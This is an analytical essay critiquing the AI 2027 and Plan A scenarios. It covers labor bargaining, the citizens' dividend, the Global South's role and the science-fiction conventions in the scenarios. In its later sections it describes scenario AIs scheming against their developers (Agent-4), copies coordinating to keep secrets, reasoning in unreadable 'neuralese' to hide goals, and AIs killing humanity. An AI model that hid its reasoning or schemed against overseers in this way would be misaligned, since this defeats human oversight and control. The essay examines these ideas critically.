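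A strike by data workers would also have to work quickly. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike lasted 148 days. If OpenBrain's data workers had begun a strike of that length on January 1, 2027, it would have ended in late May, about two months after Agent-3 had automated coding. A strike might still have delayed Agent-2 and everything after it, but the story gives too little detail to say by how much.

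### Who bargains for the citizens' dividend

Plan A depicts a greater loss of work and presents it more cheerfully. In 2033, according to a passage quoted in Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, companies run 60 million AI agents continuously at 20 times human speed, equivalent to 1.2 billion people who never sleep, or about seven times the American labor force. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* reports that AI does about 85 percent of all work by 2035. According to 80,000 Hours, 8 percent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs in 2036 or 2037.

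Everyone else lives on the citizens' dividend. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. ITmedia and Webull both put the 2035 figure at about $1 million. Alexander adjusts his amounts for extreme deflation, so the sources may differ only in how they adjust, but all the figures should be treated as approximate.

Even the first dividend, $25,000 for each of about 340 million Americans, comes to $8.5 trillion a year, more than the federal government spent in total in 2025. Raising it to $1.6 million in two years means doubling it every four months. But according to Rodriguez and Cox, countries in Plan A cap economic growth at one doubling a year, so the economy would grow only fourfold while the dividend grew 64-fold. The rest would have to come from falling prices or from paying out a larger share of the economy.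 Alexander says the dividend is pegged to computing power, whose production may also grow faster than the economy as a whole.

Plan A depends on governments keeping computing power under control for about a decade. But because the dividend is pegged to the supply of computing power, it could give most of the electorate a financial reason to vote for loosening that control.

Alexander credits voters with bringing about the dividend ("The electorate solves"). He recognizes that this needs explaining, since American voters have not usually agreed easily on large transfers of money. He explains that AI forecasters and advisers have become good enough to convince voters and politicians which policies will work, and that the alternatives include mass poverty. He calls this part of the plan a "pleasant fantasy". It includes no strikes, no party that campaigns for the dividend for years and loses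 elections before winning, and no company that spends heavily to defeat it.

In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau defends the dividend as part of how the plan works. He argues that the deal with China "breaks politically" if the public bears the disruption while a few firms keep the profits. This gives the public real power in Plan A, because the governments need its consent. But the governments seem to obtain that consent by anticipating what people would demand. If people can only accept or reject the result, they have less say over the dividend's amount, its peg or who counts as a citizen than if they had helped to draft it.

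### A payment or a share

Several groups outside the scenario were proposing something similar by 2026, but they disagreed about what people should get. In April, OpenAI published a 13-page plan for a national fund, paid for partly by AI companies, that would give money directly to citizens. Small's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (2026) reports that the plan also proposed shifting taxes from payrolls to capital and trying out four-day weeks at full pay. Altman compared the social contract he thought America needed to the New Deal. The original New Deal gave workers money and, through a 1935 law protecting their right to bargain collectively, a way to ask for more. Black Enterprise's *Here’s How Tech Leaders Envision The World After AI Wipes Out Millions* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own part of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

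Once people can't strike, it matters a great deal whether they receive payments or own shares. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares a basic income with a sovereign wealth fund, which owns assets for the public, and with capital that citizens own individually. Either kind of ownership gives people more control than a basic income, because owners can vote on what a company does. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might even give citizens more control than scattered individual holdings. As an extreme case, Epoch AI imagines giving each citizen valuable equipment fitted with a kill switch, which would restore the power to stop production that strikes used to give workers.

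Alaska shows why it matters who controls a dividend. The state has paid its residents one every year from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could at least vote against him, and most had other income. In Plan A the dividend is nearly everyone's main income, so a cut of that size would be much more serious.

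Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, rejects the premise behind all these payments. He thinks advocates of universal payouts have accepted permanently higher joblessness when they should be trying to prevent it, and he wants full employment to be the goal. Better forecasts wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what a good society looks like, but they would affect what full employment involves. If AI can do nearly every job better and more cheaply, as Plan A assumes for the 2030s, full employment would mean reserving jobs for people. Voters might well want that for teachers, judges or nurses, but they might be less keen on the makeshift government jobs of AI 2027.

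Two nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, have not waited for voters to act. They started a small "AI Dividend" that pays $1,000 a month for a year to people who have lost work or pay to AI. Thubron reports in *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI* that they planned to support 25 to 50 people and began with $300,000. That is enough for 25 people, and they hope to persuade AI companies to contribute more. An earlier experiment backed by Altman gave 1,000 people the same monthly amount. It helped them pay for food and housing and only slightly reduced their working hours, but it did not significantly improve their physical health or long-term finances. We can learn little about Plan A from these results, because most of the recipients' neighbors still had jobs.

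### Cases of organized pressure

People outside the leadership of AI companies have changed how AI develops in a few cases, though mostly at the edges.

The clearest success is the 2023 strike by Hollywood's screenwriters. Under the contract they won, studios can't reduce a writer's credit or pay by counting AI output as a writer's work, can't require a writer to use AI, and must tell writers when material they give them came from AI. The union got these terms before studios were using AI heavily, when agreeing to them cost the studios less. But the contract governs one use of AI in one industry, and it didn't slow the development of the models.

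Data workers' gains have mostly been in working conditions. Contractors who rated search results for Google got a raise in early 2023, from about $10 an hour to at least $14, after campaigning with the Alphabet Workers Union. The raise is weak evidence that data workers can affect what companies build.

Local opposition to data centers is more relevant to the plot of AI 2027, which depends on computing power. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of these were delayed rather than blocked, and a blocked project can move. Tucson's developer went ahead outside the city with a design that needed less water.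 Even so, AI 2027 includes no local opposition to OpenBrain's data centers, which are spread across the country.

The scenarios partly account for local opposition. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments create special economic zones for factories in 2028 and waive the usual rules there, which presumably removes the permits that a town council could refuse. Plan A has zones too, and Alexander mentions as a bonus that they keep the 200-story nano-assembly plant out of "your personal backyard". Local objections appear in both as an obstacle for planners to avoid, though residents might also have useful views on whether a plant should be built.

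In July 2026, more than 1,100 of the workers whom AI companies can least easily replace signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking for rules that would bind all the companies' chief executives at once. The employees of the fictional OpenBrain, by contrast, protested to keep their chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training soon after the letter, but the attack on Hugging Face that same month would probably have caused some pauses anyway. OpenAI had also helped to word the letter, so it wasn't simply a demand that workers made of their employer.

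### Speed and leverage

The scenario writers have a serious reply, which is that a union needs years to organize and an intelligence explosion might take months. Alexander thinks "even a nimble and competent government" would have trouble reacting in time. A strike also works only if the employer needs the strikers. AI 2027 compares its later economy, in which nearly all government revenue comes from AI companies and hardly any from wages, to a poor country on top of giant oil fields. In ITmedia's account of what happens without Plan A, people who lose their jobs also lose their political and economic power and come to depend on a few rulers.

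The point about speed is strong for AI 2027. About a year passes between the protest in Washington and the committee's vote, and only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union. The point is weaker for organizations that already exist. The contract that screenwriters signed in 2023 bound the studios until May 2026 without another strike, and a union at OpenBrain with a similar clause in its contract could have used it on the first day.

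Speed would hardly explain an absence of new unions, parties and pressure groups in Plan A. The plan's purpose is to buy time, and people have eleven years to organize between the deal in 2029 and superintelligence in 2040. Perhaps the dividend is so generous that people see little to fight about, or perhaps the writers, who admit that American politics is not their specialty, had less to say about it than about chips.

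The claim about leverage is harder to reconcile with the details of AI 2027 itself. By June 2027 most of the humans at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully, yet in October their protests stop the White House from replacing the chief executive. They must have some leverage that doesn't come from their research output. They know what is happening inside the company, they can talk to journalists, and the President doesn't want a public fight with them.

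Manual workers also become more valuable for a while. In 2028 the superintelligent AIs can design robots faster than anyone can build them, so displaced workers take "eye-popping" pay to work in the new factories, following an AI's instructions in every detail. The high pay suggests that companies need them. If the workers walked out that summer, they would delay both the robot economy and a military buildup. The government would surely respond harshly, and such a persuasive AI might talk them out of it. But for perhaps a year, labor has more leverage than it had before, and the story doesn't mention anyone using it.

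Plan A is probably right that strikes would have little force by the mid-2030s, when AI does 85 percent of the work in its scenario. Votes would still count as long as elections do, and the comparison with oil-producing countries suggests that this may depend on the institutions already in place. Norway had strong unions and an established parliament before it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the money. Many countries that found oil without such institutions did much worse. On this evidence, people who expect to lose their leverage have good reason to organize while they still have it, so the weakness of later strikes does not justify leaving organized labor out of the scenario.

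### Scenarios by workers and citizens

It is hard to find anything like AI 2027 written by people who expect to lose their jobs to AI, and the closest works are on other subjects. For example, a Canadian university project called Worker as Futurist helped rank-and-file Amazon workers write short stories, which it published as *The World After Amazon*. The project asked them to imagine a world without Amazon, which reverses the usual premise, found in AI 2027, that the AI company outlasts the jobs.

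In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Only about half of the ideas in the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. The public's version emphasized impartiality and making AI accessible to people with different needs more than Anthropic's did. This is some evidence that the choice of writers changes the content even when they are writing about the same system, though a list of rules isn't a scenario.

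Larsen has invited anyone making a serious attempt at a competing scenario to get in touch. None of the six other proposals he links to comes from a union. Plan A took most of a year to write, and few unions or town councils could spare that much time for a scenario as detailed. The tabletop exercises would be an easier place to start, since the organizers could give one of the seats to a union leader and see whether the committee still votes 6–4.

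## The Global South and other countries outside the two powers

Americans in these scenarios can at least vote and answer pollsters. The nearly four in five people who live outside the United States and China have even less effect on events. Some live in rich countries such as Britain or Japan, but most live in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. This loose grouping includes both India, which has landed a spacecraft on the moon, and countries where most people have no electricity.

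### What other countries do in the two stories

A country can supply something the two powers need, be territory they compete over, watch, benefit, or make decisions. The main appearances in AI 2027 and Plan A are these:

| Scenario | Who | What they do | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Taiwan | Makes most of the advanced chips while both powers move forces around it | Supplier and territory |
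| AI 2027 | Britain | Expects to test new models but doesn't see Agent-2 | Spectator |
| AI 2027 | European leaders, India, Israel, Russia | Demand a pause in October 2027 | Spectators |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Most countries | Join a world government that America controls | Beneficiaries at most |
| Plan A | Taiwan and other chipmakers | Admit American and Chinese inspectors | Suppliers |
| Plan A | Most countries | Follow the rules and receive AI, data centers and money | Beneficiaries with a small say |

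None of these countries makes a decision that changes the plot of AI 2027. European leaders come closest. When news about Agent-4 leaks, they discover that the Americans have been showing them obsolete models. They accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and hold summits, but the story then returns to Washington.

By the story's figures, these countries have more resources than they use in the plot. The American and Chinese shares in August 2027 leave roughly 20 percent of the world's AI-relevant computing power for everyone else, as much as OpenBrain has and twice what China has. It presumably belongs to dozens of owners, who couldn't easily train one large model together. But China's companies pool their resources in the story, as America's do in the slowdown ending, and nobody suggests that Europe, Japan and India might do the same.

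### Observers who do not really vote

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. He adds that even this "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI, but calls it "a nice gesture". He notes that these are his own opinions and that the project hasn't endorsed them.

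The plan itself offers other countries more in one respect. The AI Futures Project wants "dozens of companies globally" to reach the frontier, in several countries. According to ITmedia, the plan has most countries joining a consortium by 2030 and spreads computing power and robot production among third countries so that no country or company has a monopoly. A country with its own frontier company and robot factories would have bargaining power.

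The Global South could have little formal power under the AI Futures Project's plan. An AI training method would be banned worldwide if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considered it unsafe, so each country's share of the vote would depend on how clout is measured. If votes were weighted by population, India would have about 18 percent and the United States about 4 percent. If they were weighted by computing power, the United States would have a majority by itself.

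Plan A includes an example in which the whole world can debate the safety of a new kind of AI, but the American and Chinese leaders decide whether to ban it. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Because all research is public, researchers around the world notice and argue about whether it is safe. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The US President calls Xi Jinping, they yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

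A review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this is not a decision procedure and asks whether either power would let other nations cast a tiebreaking vote. One of Plan A's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and decided to let the nations "muddle through". He thought the plan would still improve on the status quo, partly because more countries would have frontier AI.

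Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chips in the regulated data centers would eventually have software that lets "either China or the US" halt them at any time. If that covers data centers everywhere, a Brazilian company could reach the frontier on chips that China or the US could turn off, while Brazil could not turn off chips in either country.

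Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a different design, in which every founding member would have access to the kill switches. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and win most decisions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other founders would still be far from equal to the United States, but they could stop something they thought dangerous, which they can't do under Plan A except by persuading one of the two powers.

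### Those who make the future and those who receive it

*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, is the best-known decolonial account of AI. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI, so this was partly criticism from inside the industry. The paper starts from "coloniality", the idea that colonial patterns of power survive after the colonies become independent. Colonial powers took labor and raw materials from the periphery, made decisions at the center, and described the results as progress they were bringing to everyone.

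Mohamed and his coauthors find patterns in AI similar to those of colonialism. Companies hire poorly paid workers in poorer countries to label data, test products where the law protects people less, and leave those countries out when they write the rules. Mohamed and his coauthors propose decolonial theory as a tool for foresight. A forecaster who knows this history should ask, before a new technology arrives, who it will harm.

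Some writers in and about the Global South describe the danger similarly. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that countries such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia could become "data mines, testing grounds, or surveillance customers" for someone else's AI strategy. CAS Strategies' *The Global Majority AI Agenda* complains that many countries are absent from the bodies that make the important decisions.

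On this reading, AI 2027 repeats an old division between people who make the future and people who receive it. The description is accurate, but the division doesn't run only between rich and poor countries. Almost all Americans are also among those who receive the future, as are Britain and France, which had the largest colonial empires. Someone with no colonial assumptions would write much the same story if they believed that a few hundred people in California would decide everything. AI 2027 is also a prediction, and it could be correct even if the outcome is unjust.

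The criticism is stronger against Plan A, because it could have recommended something else. Plan A might answer that a deal between two countries is hard enough, and that adding 190 more would make it impossible. Nuclear diplomacy partly supports this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and promised the rest help with peaceful nuclear power if they agreed not to build their own. Nearly every country eventually accepted this, though it resembles the exchange that Alexander describes. But India refused to sign, because it thought the treaty divided the world permanently into two classes, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. India has many more software engineers now than it had nuclear physicists then, and Plan A's consortium would have to plan for a similar refusal.

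### What Kenya supplies and what it lacks

The scenarios include careful counts of chips and gigawatts, but little about AI's other inputs or where they come from. Kenya provides examples of several of these inputs.

In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had hired a contractor, Sama, whose workers in Kenya read and labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train a filter to recognize them. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. At $2 an hour, the 20,000 people who record their work for OpenBrain in AI 2027 would cost $80 million a year instead of $4 billion.

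The two jobs are different, and a professional who can solve a week-long engineering problem would earn more than a content labeler anywhere. The AI Futures Project could also argue that labeling is disappearing, since OpenBrain increasingly uses AIs to train other AIs. But OpenBrain hopes its first agent will be "harmless," and companies first taught their models what counts as harm with the help of workers like those in Nairobi.

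In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain's data centers draw 2 gigawatts of electricity in late 2025. Kenya's entire national grid, in a country of more than 50 million people, peaked at about 2.3 gigawatts that year. Many governments have difficulty borrowing to build more capacity. The United Nations trade agency UNCTAD counted 3.4 billion people in countries that spend more on interest payments than on either health or education.

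Language is another gap. The models in AI 2027 train on "approximately one internet's worth of text". In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers often use, over 40 percent of pages are in English and fewer than one in a thousand are in Swahili, which more than 100 million people speak. Training on the internet therefore gives a model much less information about how Kenyans talk to each other than about how Americans do.

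Adding Kenya to AI 2027 would probably not change who wins. OpenBrain could find data workers elsewhere, and automating AI research doesn't require Swahili. By the tests for omissions, leaving Kenya out is mostly a limit of scope. Leaving countries out matters more when the story turns to AI's economic effects. In the scenario, AI automates coding in early 2027, and India's technology industry employs more than five million people, many of whom write software for foreign clients. The US government eventually taxes the AI companies and pays a basic income, but India can't easily tax OpenBrain, and AI 2027 never explains how Indian programmers would support themselves.

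Plan A at least promises other countries a share of the wealth, but Alexander gives figures only for the American dividend.

### Futures imagined elsewhere

People outside the two powers also have pictures of the future with AI, and some researchers have asked them about it. Hautala and Heino (2023), in *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore*, interviewed 35 people who worked on AI or robotics, 26 of them in industry and nine in universities. They asked for the best future, the worst, and the likeliest, and arranged the answers along three lines:

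| Best future | Worst future | Where the likely future falls |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and AI live together, and life has meaning | AI controls and destroys humans | Near the best |
| People use AI to innovate in a sustainable, democratic society | Inequality grows, and people fear their dependence on technology | In between |
| The economy is sustainable and power is dispersed | Efficiency comes first and corporations hold the power | Near the worst |

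These practitioners could imagine AI destroying humanity, but on average they expected to live with it reasonably well. They did expect corporations to end up with too much power. AI 2027 takes both dangers seriously, though in its race ending the companies lose their power to the AIs.

The interviews date from 2018 and 2019, and Hautala and Heino point out that the practitioners did not foresee how fast AI would improve. They might be more worried about losing control now. Only six of them were women, and Finland and Singapore are both rich. The study also defines futures imaginaries as individual interpretations, whereas Jasanoff's imaginaries are collective. The two countries' national AI strategies are closer to a collective vision. Both compare AI to electricity, which spreads through a society as people find uses for it and which nobody expects to take over. Finland wanted to use AI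 in every sector, and Singapore in chosen activities such as freight planning and border control.

African governments met in Kigali, Rwanda, on 3 April 2025, the day AI 2027 came out. Their declaration proposed a $60 billion fund for African AI, to pay for things like computing power, training and local companies. Like "atoms for development", the South Korean vision of nuclear power, the declaration presents technology as a way to develop the economy. The sum is large for Africa, but it would cover only about a month of spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated at $670 billion in a single year.

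In February 2026 India hosted the first global AI summit in the Global South. *Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, said the summit would give special attention to sharing the benefits of AI across all regions. In Latin America, Chile's national AI center has led a group of institutions building Latam-GPT, an open model trained on more of the region's own texts. The group aims to represent Latin America better, not to reach AGI before OpenAI.

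The United States and China are also courting other countries. The United States has an AI partnership with India, according to the Atlantic Council, and an agreement with Japan on critical materials for AI. China promotes AI for farming and reducing poverty in a plan that Patel (2025) summarizes for a South African institute. It has also pushed for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries among them. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the Global South as "neither a monolithic bloc nor a passive rule-taker" and sorts its members into four types. China has an interest in flattering these governments, but this description is more accurate than any that treats them as one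 group.

Hardly any of these documents describes superintelligence, partly because governments rarely publish strategies that envisage human extinction. The American AI Action Plan doesn't either. Some people outside the United States also think AGI is worth worrying about. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) addresses governments that might otherwise leave the subject to the countries building it. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right about the risks, a strategy for using AI on farms will not protect a country from them.

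### Whether countries without chips can change the outcome

The scenario writers' best reply is that they are describing power as it is. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing. It forecasts that the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects will together supply perhaps 2 percent of global computing power, and concludes that AI will remain "a two-horse race". ECFR counts 73 leading models from the United States and China in 2024 and 13 from everywhere else. Brazil has about 2.6 percent of the world's people, but a speaker quoted in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* put its share of computing power at 0.2 percent.

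One way to escape this would be to pool resources. ECFR proposes a club of "middle powers", including the EU, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that such countries could probably gather enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would take much more money. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many work outside the two powers, because it includes people from other countries who have moved to them. The Blueprint suggests "calling home" these researchers.

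Events in 2026 gave these countries a stronger reason to try to build their own frontier AI. In June the American government shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, over a domestic cybersecurity concern. It used export controls because they were the quickest tool available, and American allies lost access as a side effect. Leicht had doubted that middle powers needed a frontier system of their own. In *The Moonshot* (2026), he argues that if frontier AI matters as much as it seems to, and America is this unpredictable, they have to build one whatever it costs. He also admits that they have failed for years to get near the frontier.

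A coalition's chances depend heavily on the scenario. In AI 2027 a three-month lag is enormous, and a dozen governments would need longer than that to agree on basic decisions such as where to build a data center. In Plan A the research is public, the two powers hold back, and a coalition would have ten years to catch up. Alexander's claim that no other country can do much with AI is plausible in AI 2027 but rather odd in Plan A, where dozens of companies around the world are supposed to reach the frontier.

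The other source of power is the supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that frontier AI is easier to govern because it needs a steady supply of advanced chips from a few producers. Several companies in this supply chain are based outside both powers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and two South Korean companies make most of the specialized memory they need.

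These chokepoints work slowly. If the Netherlands stopped selling machines, existing factories and chips would keep running. OpenBrain gets from Agent-2 to Agent-4 in about eight months, mostly on chips it already has or has ordered. If South Korea refused to sell memory, the effect would come sooner, but possibly still too late.

Dependence on the United States is a further obstacle. The Netherlands has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, largely under American pressure, so the best-known use of this chokepoint has served one of the two powers. ASML depends on American components, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection. Alexander calls such places "client states kept on very short leashes", which is harsh but has some basis.

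Countries in the Global South control fewer chokepoints, and those they do control are less directly tied to AI. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines around three-quarters of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, by which time the price had more than doubled. A poor country can therefore move a world market, but most cobalt goes into batteries, and the higher price would barely affect an AI company's costs.

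Supply chains give other countries much more influence over Plan A, which needs inspectors in the chip factories for a decade or more. According to Alexander, the United States and China "simply tell" the factories to sell only to licensed customers. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could ask for something in return, such as a real vote in the consortium or a switch of their own. Alexander says every country except America behaves naturally in the scenario, and if the Dutch government did, it would at least make some demand. Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* suggests that Europe could develop the verification technology and act as a trusted third party, which might appeal to the United States and China because neither believes the other's auditors.

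## Conventions borrowed from science fiction

AI 2027 can leave out most of the world's countries partly because it is a story, and a story needs only a few actors. Many of its plot devices are familiar from science fiction and spy thrillers. They can still be realistic, since real spies do steal technology. But each device makes some events easier to write than others, which affects what can happen in the scenario.

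### Six conventions in AI 2027

*AI 2027* invents the companies OpenBrain and DeepCent but uses the real names of Nvidia, TSMC, the *New York Times* and the Tianwan nuclear plant. The President, the General Secretary and OpenBrain's chief executive have titles but no names. The invented company names were meant to avoid singling out a real company, which is fair, but an invented company also has no past. OpenAI has investors, lawsuits and a chief executive whose habits journalists have described for years. A writer who used OpenAI would have to explain any behavior that didn't fit that record, whereas OpenBrain can have whatever lead and character the plot requires.

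The AI models in AI 2027 succeed one another as characters, from Agent-0 to Agent-5. Training in the story is continuous, and Agent-2 changes a little every day, yet each model has its own moral character. Agent-2 mostly shares its makers' goals, Agent-3 doesn't but isn't working against them, and Agent-4 schemes. Dividing a gradual process into separate characters gives the story a clear moment for a villain to enter. The many copies of each model also act as one person. By September 2027 OpenBrain's staff talk about what "Agent-4 thinks", meaning all 300,000 copies, so the copies can keep a secret and carry out a plan together. AI 2027 argues for this by comparing the copies to an organization, which tries to survive even if its individual members don't mind being replaced.

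The theft of Agent-2 resembles the plot of a heist film. The thieves use an insider's password to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4 percent of the model from each. Each piece is roughly 100 gigabytes and takes a couple of minutes to leave the data center, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. Knowledge usually moves between countries more slowly, through papers, products and people who change jobs. The quick theft keeps China close enough for the race to stay tense. The scenario departs from the genre when Russia also tries to steal the model and fails because it started too late, an anticlimax that most thrillers would leave out.

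AI 2027 has a small cast of characters who argue in private. The safety team makes its case against Agent-4 in "a series of extremely tense meetings", which almost nobody outside OpenBrain knows about. With so few people present, a couple of votes can decide the future, and outsiders can hardly affect the plot until they learn what is happening. The plot therefore depends on a whistleblower, whose leaked memo makes the dispute public and causes a crisis overnight. Slower influences, such as an insurer refusing to cover OpenBrain, have little information to act on.

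The fork comes late, under the heading "Choose Your Ending", which recalls children's adventure books in which the reader decides what the hero does next. Here the choice is the committee's 6–4 vote, so one decision replaces many smaller ones.

The last convention is the leap into space. AI 2027 spends a chapter on each month of 2027, but its race ending covers the five years after humanity's extinction in one paragraph. It then gives the distances to Alpha Centauri and the edge of the galaxy. The story ends, "Earth-born civilization has a glorious future ahead of it—but not with us." The foreword quotes Sam Altman's phrase "glorious future," so the ending repeats his promise but excludes humans from it. On this scale, nothing on Earth can still go differently. The leap is also part of the forecast, since Alexander's summary in *Introducing AI 2027* has space colonization starting around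 2030.

### Alexander's part

According to the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the team's content "in an engaging style", and "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". In *Introducing AI 2027*, however, Alexander takes no credit for the forecast or for most of the writing. He compares himself, appearing on a podcast about the scenario, to a Hollywood actor who sits beside an aid expert so that people will listen to the expert.

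If Alexander mostly changed the wording, he may have added the jokes, but the theft, the leak and the betrayal were probably in the plot before he started. A critic who thinks the plot is too much like a film should therefore direct that criticism at the forecasters.

The rewriting makes AI 2027 harder to use as a forecast, because readers can't tell which sentences the forecasters would defend. Most will guess that Peter Thiel's flying car is a joke, but it is less clear whether anyone would defend the General Secretary's suspicion of software companies, or the charming video avatars Agent-5 uses to talk to members of Congress.

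### From Good and Vinge to AI 2027

The intelligence explosion, the main event in the plot of AI 2027, is a much older idea. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces the idea of runaway AI to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered it in the 1940s and rejected it. Two decades later, I. J. Good described a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good added that people would have to be able to control the first such machine, and remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction raised this point.

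Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction novelist, predicted in a 1993 essay that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 and cause a "singularity", after which the old ways of predicting events would fail. He thought science fiction writers had been the first to encounter this problem, because they couldn't write convincingly about a future run by minds greater than their own.

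AI 2027 compares guessing the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It describes a specific strategy anyway, because a story that stopped at "the AI finds a way to win" would have taught little. It also explains that its forecast through 2026 relies heavily on extending straight-line trends, and that events become much less predictable once AI speeds up AI research. Most of the borrowed conventions come after that point, including the closed silo, the theft, the scheming AI, the leak and the fork. The scenario may use familiar plots where data ran out, or a world with such AI might really be more dramatic, in which case an accurate account would also resemble a thriller.

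Grba argues that science fiction about AI can supply metaphors and thought experiments but not valid forecasts, because it is drama made for popular consumption. He also warns that its appeal can make certain ideas seem established whether or not they are sound. The warning is reasonable, but Good's argument depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier, rather than on any novel, and researchers can investigate whether it does. Grba also complains that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* doesn't explain how superintelligence would come about. AI 2027 at least tries to, with a forecast for each stage between automated coding and superintelligence.

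### Technology that works inside a story

David Kirby, who studies how scientists and filmmakers work together, coined the term "diegetic prototype" for a technology that does not yet exist but works within the world of a story (its "diegesis"). The characters use it as if it were ordinary, so the audience comes to think of it as achievable and often as worth having. In the 2002 film *Minority Report*, a detective sorts through video by waving his hands in front of a screen. John Underkoffler, the adviser who designed this interface for the film, later founded a company to sell real ones.

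The most important diegetic prototype in AI 2027 is "neuralese", a way for an AI to think without words. Many models reason by writing out their thoughts in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, each one carries about 16.6 bits of information (2^16.6 ≈ 100,000). The model's internal state contains thousands of numbers, so feeding that state back into the model could pass on over 1,000 times as much information as a token does. But people could no longer read the model's reasoning, which makes it much easier for Agent-4 to hide its goals.

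The main text introduces neuralese in a single sentence, as a technology that works, and the reservations appear only in a box that the reader has to open. In the box, the AI Futures Project cites a 2024 paper from Meta that implemented the idea, but adds that, to its knowledge, no leading company had yet used it in its best models. The team guesses that the gains were still too small to make up for slower training, and forecasts that this would change by April 2027.

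Kirby focused mostly on films that make a technology attractive, whereas neuralese is a warning. A closer match is Safer-1, a model in the slowdown ending that reasons in plain English so that researchers can catch it plotting. Readers may well conclude that readable reasoning is achievable and would keep people in control, and they may be right, but its success in a story is not evidence for that.

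### Three kinds of fiction

A film and a company's research plan can describe the same invention with very different effects. Belsunces Gonçalves, in *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*, an article he wrote with Wenzel Mehnert for the technology assessment journal TATuP in July 2026, distinguishes three kinds of fiction about technology:

- **Science fiction** imagines technology from outside research and industry, often to comment on the present.
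- **Fictional technofutures** borrow from science fiction to explain or promote real projects. When Jeff Bezos presented Amazon's delivery drones, he said that they looked like science fiction but weren't.
- **Sociotechnical fictions**, the term from his paper on deep hype, come from inside research and industry, where people treat something unproven as a fact.

The same idea can move from one kind to another. The interface in *Minority Report* began as science fiction. It became a fictional technofuture when engineers referred to it, and a sociotechnical fiction when it entered prototypes and research plans. The three kinds differ in the authority behind an idea, so a realistic film is still science fiction.

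The article's examples of sociotechnical fictions include AGI, superintelligence and nuclear fusion. Physicists produce fusion reactions routinely, although no power plant runs on them yet. So calling AGI a sociotechnical fiction doesn't mean that it can't be built.

AI 2027 has something of all three. Its plot devices come from science fiction, and it makes the same move as Bezos. In May 2027 most people in the story still underestimate AI, partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction". Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that the last decade is full of things that sounded like science fiction and then became real. A reader who dismisses the scenario as science fiction is therefore doing what the story portrays as a mistake. This clever device would work equally well in a scenario that was wrong.

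Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert argue that technology executives borrow science fiction's inventions but ignore its criticism of them. Altman, for instance, has cited the genre's long interest in AI as a sign that people have always wanted it. AI 2027 keeps the criticism by depicting advanced AI systems that kill nearly everyone.

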